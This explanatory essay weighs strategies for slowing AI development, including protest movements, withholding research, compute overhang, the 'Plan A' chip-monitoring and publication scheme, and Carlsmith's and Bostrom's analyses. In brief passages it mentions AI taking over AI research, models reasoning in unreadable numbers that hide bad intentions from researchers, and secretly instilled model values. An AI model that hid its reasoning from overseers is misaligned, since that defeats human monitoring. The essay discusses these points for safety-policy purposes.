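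The freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. At its height, it had about 70% support in polls, and in June 1982 perhaps a million people marched in New York. Most of the states that voted on a freeze approved it. The House passed a nonbinding resolution in 1983, but the following year Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 states. The two countries never adopted a freeze, but in 1987 they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles.

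People still disagree about what the nuclear freeze movement achieved. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, looks to it for lessons on restraining AI. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Admirers can say that protest pushed Reagan towards negotiation, while critics can credit his military build-up or the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The history does show that a movement can have favourable polls, crowds and ballot victories and still not get the measure it asked for.

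Advocates of a pause also cite women's suffrage, Prohibition and the campaign against drunk driving. These movements won laws, but a list of famous successes is weak evidence of how often protest works, since most failed movements aren't famous. Prohibition is also an odd model because campaigners spent decades winning it and the United States repealed it after 13 years.

Comparing how countries reacted to the same event is more informative. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight reactors within months and decided to close the rest by 2022. Britain and France kept theirs. A strong movement against nuclear power had existed in Germany since the 1970s, and an earlier government had already passed a law to phase it out. This suggests that a movement can prepare a country to act when an accident happens. But Germany also got less than a quarter of its electricity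 from nuclear power, while France got about three quarters, so giving it up was much easier for Germany.

California and the federal government allow a similar comparison, since both faced the same incidents in 2026. Within a day of Coxon's resignation, Governor Newsom was announcing new laws in California, while Congress had none ready. Preparation may well have made the difference, since campaigners had been working on AI safety bills in California since 2024. Newsom's political position may also have mattered, because he was a Democrat with presidential ambitions and didn't have to get a bill past Trump.

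## When a slowdown helps most, and whether the two strategies conflict

Withholding a result can delay AI this year, while a pause requires governments to act and might not come until AI is much more dangerous. The usefulness of each delay depends on what people can do with the extra time. It also matters whether the two strategies help or hinder each other, since the same people often support both.

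### A month now or a month later

Suppose safety researchers can have one extra month, either now or just before somebody builds a dangerous system. If they take it now, they can study today's models, train new researchers and help officials draft laws. If they wait, they will have much more capable models to study, and those models may do some of the research. According to *Slowing AI*, researchers will also know more about what the dangerous system will look like, so they will waste less time on the wrong designs. Belrose noted that much of the theory written before GPT-3 was about the wrong designs.

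A company can also spend a late month making the dangerous model itself safer, which isn't possible before the model exists. It could perhaps retrain the model with a method that costs more but is easier to check. But some preparations, such as negotiating a treaty or training a generation of researchers, take years and can't be done in a month just before the danger. *Slowing AI* concludes that, roughly, late time is more valuable than early time, though it's unclear by how much.

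Part of an early delay may also be lost before it becomes useful. In the 2023 argument over Conjecture's essay, Christiano suggested that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous AI only half a year closer, because chips, investment and training new staff take time regardless. Similarly, if researchers hold AI back by a month, the field might later catch up by half a month, which would shorten the last stage before dangerous AI by the same amount. The gain and loss cancel if time in that last stage is twice as valuable as early time, and the delay does more harm than good if it is five times as valuable.

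Christiano used these numbers to illustrate an argument, and he still thought that faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful on balance. There is also a little evidence against his argument. One researcher looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found no sign that a large advance changed the rate of progress afterwards. If AI works like this, most of an early delay would last. But the analysis was preliminary and unpublished, with limited data and no rigorous statistics.

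How much of a delay companies can later make up probably depends on what researchers hold back. Companies can adopt a simple prompting trick soon after they hear about it and recover much of the lost time. But a chip factory takes years to build, so a company that starts building two years late can't easily catch up.

### Pausing now or waiting

Some people would therefore save a pause for later, when AI can help with safety research. Others want one as soon as possible, because governments can't stop an industry overnight and a pause planned for the last moment may come too late. They also expect that the temptation to keep developing AI will grow. AI that can do an expert's job would be enormously profitable, and it might speed up capabilities research more than safety research. But if such AI puts many people out of work, voters may demand a pause that they wouldn't support today.

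The two sides also disagree about whether a first pause would make a second one easier. A first pause would show that governments can carry one out, and inspectors would already be in place. But if nothing useful came of it, people might refuse another. The 2023 open letter may have weakened later warnings in this way, although it didn't produce a pause.

A company can use up its lead more easily than the public's patience. A developer six months ahead of its rivals can stop for six months without falling behind, but only once. *Slowing AI* notes that some measures use up this lead and others preserve it. A temporary ban on training runs above a certain size stops the leader while its rivals catch up to the limit, whereas raising the price of computing slows everyone about equally. Keeping ideas from spreading mostly slows the followers, so a leading company that withholds research now may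 be able to pause for longer later without falling behind. This matters for Anthropic, whose current policy doesn't require it to pause if it lacks a significant lead.

All of this assumes that there is still an early period. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI will have completely taken over AI research. He gave this estimate in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. If he is right, an early pause and a late one are about two years apart, and governments that want the late one have to start preparing immediately.

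### Compute overhang

A pause can make the period after it more dangerous if companies keep buying chips while nobody may train larger models, because unused computing power builds up. This buildup, called a compute overhang, was one of Belrose's objections to a pause.

Suppose the computing a company can afford for one training run triples every year, and governments halt larger runs for two years. The table shows the largest run a company could make in each case, as a multiple of today's largest. The numbers are invented.

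| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Halt on training only | 1 | 1 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Halt on training and on new chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

If governments halt training for two years but let the growth in chips continue, the largest run grows ninefold on the day the halt ends. That larger model arrives about when it would have anyway, and researchers never get a year with a model three times the size of today's to find out what goes wrong with it. They do get two years with today's models, and companies may discover fewer new methods while they can't test them at scale. If governments also stop the growth in chips, every later increase in model size comes two years later, and no increase is larger than it would have been.

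The jump would probably be smaller than the table suggests. Companies that can't train new models would have less reason to buy chips, although they would still need many to serve customers. Governments could also lift the limit gradually, allowing a run of size 3 before one of size 9. That would work well if the pause ended as planned, but nobody would enforce the intermediate limits if it ended because a country withdrew.

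Kokotajlo is particularly worried that a deal could collapse and companies might then go back to racing with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. At the growth rate in the table, computing power would increase tenfold in a little over two years and a hundredfold in a little over four.

Another response to overhangs is to avoid them by getting as much as possible out of existing models now. Conjecture rejected this because drawing out a model's unused abilities also makes AI more capable. Nobody knows which abilities are safe to add to which model, so Conjecture thought each addition risked a catastrophe and that the risk grew as models improved.

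A participant in the debate that followed described two extreme cases. In the first, existing machines are already enough for AGI (an overhang), and it hasn't arrived only because nobody has noticed. Pointing this out would obviously be a mistake. In the second, AGI will certainly arrive in a given year, and someone can choose to get half of the remaining progress immediately, followed by a long period with none. That would be a good choice, because safety researchers would have years to study advanced models. The real world is somewhere in between, and it's hard to be confident that progress made today will be followed by an equally long lull. That seems a good reason not to speed AI up deliberately, but a much weaker reason to oppose a pause that also covers chips.

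### Where the strategies compete and support each other

Withholding research costs very little, so it hardly competes with a political campaign for donations. A buyout would compete heavily. The $2 billion a year in the earlier example would pay for about two thousand campaigns the size of the one Irreplaceable launched in December, but would buy less than a week of delay. People are harder to share than money, because a campaign needs safety researchers to explain the danger and design inspections, and they can't do their research while they're talking to legislators.

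The more serious conflict is over information. Voters and officials need evidence that AI is dangerous, and companies keep much of it private. In Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, a METR employee describes how hard it was to prepare a public report on whether companies might lose control of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to show that each question was obviously connected to this risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and publicity staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could black out anything.

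For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had sent. When more people joined, they raised many points the group had missed. A friend of the METR employee compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

These were mostly commercial secrets. A safety researcher can withhold a training method and still publish evidence of danger. But a convincing demonstration that a model can do something alarming may also show other people how to make it do so. And a group that asks for drastic laws because of dangers it won't describe will have trouble persuading anyone who doesn't already trust it.

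METR's report also depended on the companies' cooperation, which a hostile campaign could put at risk. Evaluators who need to stay on good terms with the companies may be reluctant to criticise them. A law that guaranteed access would remove both problems, so in the long run a successful campaign could give researchers more access than good relations do. Until a campaign succeeds, one organisation will probably find it difficult to both campaign and evaluate.

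Restraint by researchers can help a campaign in return. If someone says AI may kill everyone while working to make it more powerful, people may suspect her of advertising it. A researcher who gives up her job or a result that would have made her famous is harder to dismiss, and elected leaders responded quickly when Coxon publicly resigned. But a researcher who quietly withholds a result gets no such attention, because few people know she had one.

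### Publishing research under an enforced slowdown

Some advocates of slowing AI now think research should be much more open. Kokotajlo argues against building general AI in secret because secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to do safety research or notice dangerous practices, and because a company could give its models values that nobody else knows about. If those models later did much of the world's work, whoever chose the values would have enormous power.

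In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls the strategy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Under the plan, the two countries agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, publish nearly all frontier research, let other companies and countries catch up, and make the progress reversible in case the agreement fails. According to 80,000 Hours, the team puts the chance of anything like this happening at 5–20%.

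Enforcement would begin with locating existing AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the team's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of them, partly from manufacturers' sales records. The governments would move these chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors could install monitoring devices and check them for tampering. The devices would take a year or two to develop.

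To deal with the overhang, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could easily defend data centres so close to its rival, so if the agreement collapsed, each would destroy its new chips to keep the other from taking them. This might work, but it requires both governments to destroy some of the world's most valuable equipment when they no longer trust each other.

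Companies would publish their code, training methods and experiments, but keep customers' data and the models' weights private. Research data centres could send out only about a megabyte per second, so stealing a ten-terabyte model would take almost four months, even with the entire connection. Anyone could pay to run experiments on the latest models.

This is nearly the opposite of MIRI's policy, although Kokotajlo and MIRI fear much the same thing. Today, a company that publishes a better training method helps every other company build a stronger model. Under Plan A, other companies could read about the method but couldn't use it for a forbidden training run, because inspectors would enforce the ban by watching their chips. Safety researchers everywhere could use the published work, and thousands of outsiders could look for violations.

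Publication would also make it less profitable to look for new methods, since competitors could copy them at once. Most current models, for example, reason in words that people can read, which helps researchers notice bad intentions. A company might get better results by letting its model reason in numbers people can't read, and it has an incentive to try before a rival does. If all research were public, the company could see that no rival was trying, and it would have to share any advantage it found.

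Governments might still prefer a more limited kind of openness. Plan A's authors made rough guesses about three versions:

| | New methods and data that leak | All progress that secret projects could use | Safety information the public would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all research | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Publish edited reports from inspectors | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Isolate researchers and inspectors | 14% | 7% | 0% |

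In the second column, the authors assume that half of all progress comes from methods and data and half from computing power, and that the computing half leaks only if someone steals the weights. They guess that 10% of the weights would leak with nearly full publication. Averaging this with 67% for methods and data gives about 38%. The authors accept this leakage because they fear badly designed rules more than secret projects, which would have few chips. They would also limit the discovery of new methods and get most further progress from larger training runs, since inspectors can guard chips much better than ideas.

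Critics point out that nobody can withdraw a method after publishing it. Someone might use it to improve a model whose weights are already public. If the agreement failed, everyone would return to the race knowing everyone else's methods. By publishing, the companies would also lose much of their most valuable property, and the United States would lose part of its lead over China. The METR employee likes the idea but expects to have to settle for outside auditors.

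Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. But if they do, publishing American research before China agrees to limits would help them keep advancing. It would make more sense to keep new methods private until both countries can enforce an agreement, and publish them afterwards.

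### One author's odds

One of Plan A's authors estimates a 95% chance of a great future if the world follows Plan A competently for ten years, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown, and 20% with no slowdown. By these estimates, a crude slowdown raises the chance by 30 percentage points, and running it well raises it by another 45.

In a crude slowdown, governments limit computing power equally for everyone and make no exceptions for safety research, because officials can't tell it from capabilities research. In a good one, researchers have capable AI systems to help them early on and study the kinds of AI that will matter later. Companies also accept less efficient training methods when these are safer. The author thinks five years of this kind of slowdown could reduce the danger more than ten years spent at a low level of capability would.

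These numbers are his opinion rather than evidence, because nobody has observed any ten-year AI slowdown. He also helped write the plan he rates best. Kokotajlo, who worked on the same plan, puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it.

The 95% estimate also depends on governments carrying out the plan well. Another member of the team guesses that an international slowdown has a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If a failed slowdown leaves the world with the same 20% chance of a great future as no slowdown, a slowdown that starts out well has a 57.5% chance of leading to one, and a crude slowdown has a 35% chance. The slowdown that starts out well is still better, but the gap between them halves. If the failure also released a large overhang, the world could be worse off than if nobody had slowed down.

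### Carlsmith's analysis of restraint

In March 2026 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, published a long essay on whether restraint in AI development is worthwhile and achievable. He supports serious efforts to slow AI when safety requires it, though he takes most of the objections seriously.

Carlsmith began with an ideal slowdown that everyone obeys and that ends at the right time. Such a slowdown would still prolong exposure to other dangers, which is the downside GiveWell's model measured. He put the average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety work reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thought this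 would be quite easy for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

Nick Bostrom had reached a less patient conclusion earlier in 2026 by considering only people alive today. He favoured a delay of a few years at most, starting once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. In his model, how fast the risk from AI falls matters much more than whether it starts at 20% or 99%. Bostrom assumed a much higher risk of death, 2.5% a year. Carlsmith considers that too high and also gives great weight to future generations. But both analyses support a delay of a few years while safety research is progressing rapidly, which is more likely when researchers have advanced models to study.

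Carlsmith was less confident about real slowdowns, mainly because governments can't track ideas as easily as they can count chips. He cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer stops and that trend continues, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half.

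Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since fewer people would work on new methods, with fewer chips for experiments. If it took sixteen months to halve the computing needed, both times would double. This gives withholding a larger role than in an unrestricted race, because methods that stay private can't help a secret project. That is also the strongest argument against Plan A's openness, which would give secret projects most new methods in exchange for better safety research and rules.

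Carlsmith also saw why governments might struggle to maintain secrecy. If a pause ends step by step, someone has to judge whether the next model is safe. Within one country, a company can show its secrets to a regulator, but an international regulator would employ people from rival countries, so each government would expect its secrets to leak. Publishing everything, as in Plan A, would solve this, but Carlsmith thought the leading country's security services would hate it. If they refuse, governments may have to choose between a simple halt and a slowdown in which each country judges its own models.

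Like Grace, he didn't think rivals were bound to race, since each side's best choice may be to do what the other does. He added that a government that assumes its rival will cheat can cause the race it fears. Restraint that others can see, such as Anthropic's announced delay, may therefore help more than the same delay kept private, but it won't sway a rival that thinks the danger is imaginary.

His greatest worry about restraint, like one of Belrose's, was that it could concentrate power. Finding secret research into new methods might require frightening levels of surveillance. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian countries. He thought these drawbacks might eventually outweigh the benefits of a particular slowdown, even if AI still posed a serious risk.

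Carlsmith disagreed with people who want the AI safety community to give up technical work and campaign only for a ban. If a pause lasts just a few years, researchers have to use it to learn how to make AI safe, and they will get much less done if nobody has worked on the problem beforehand.
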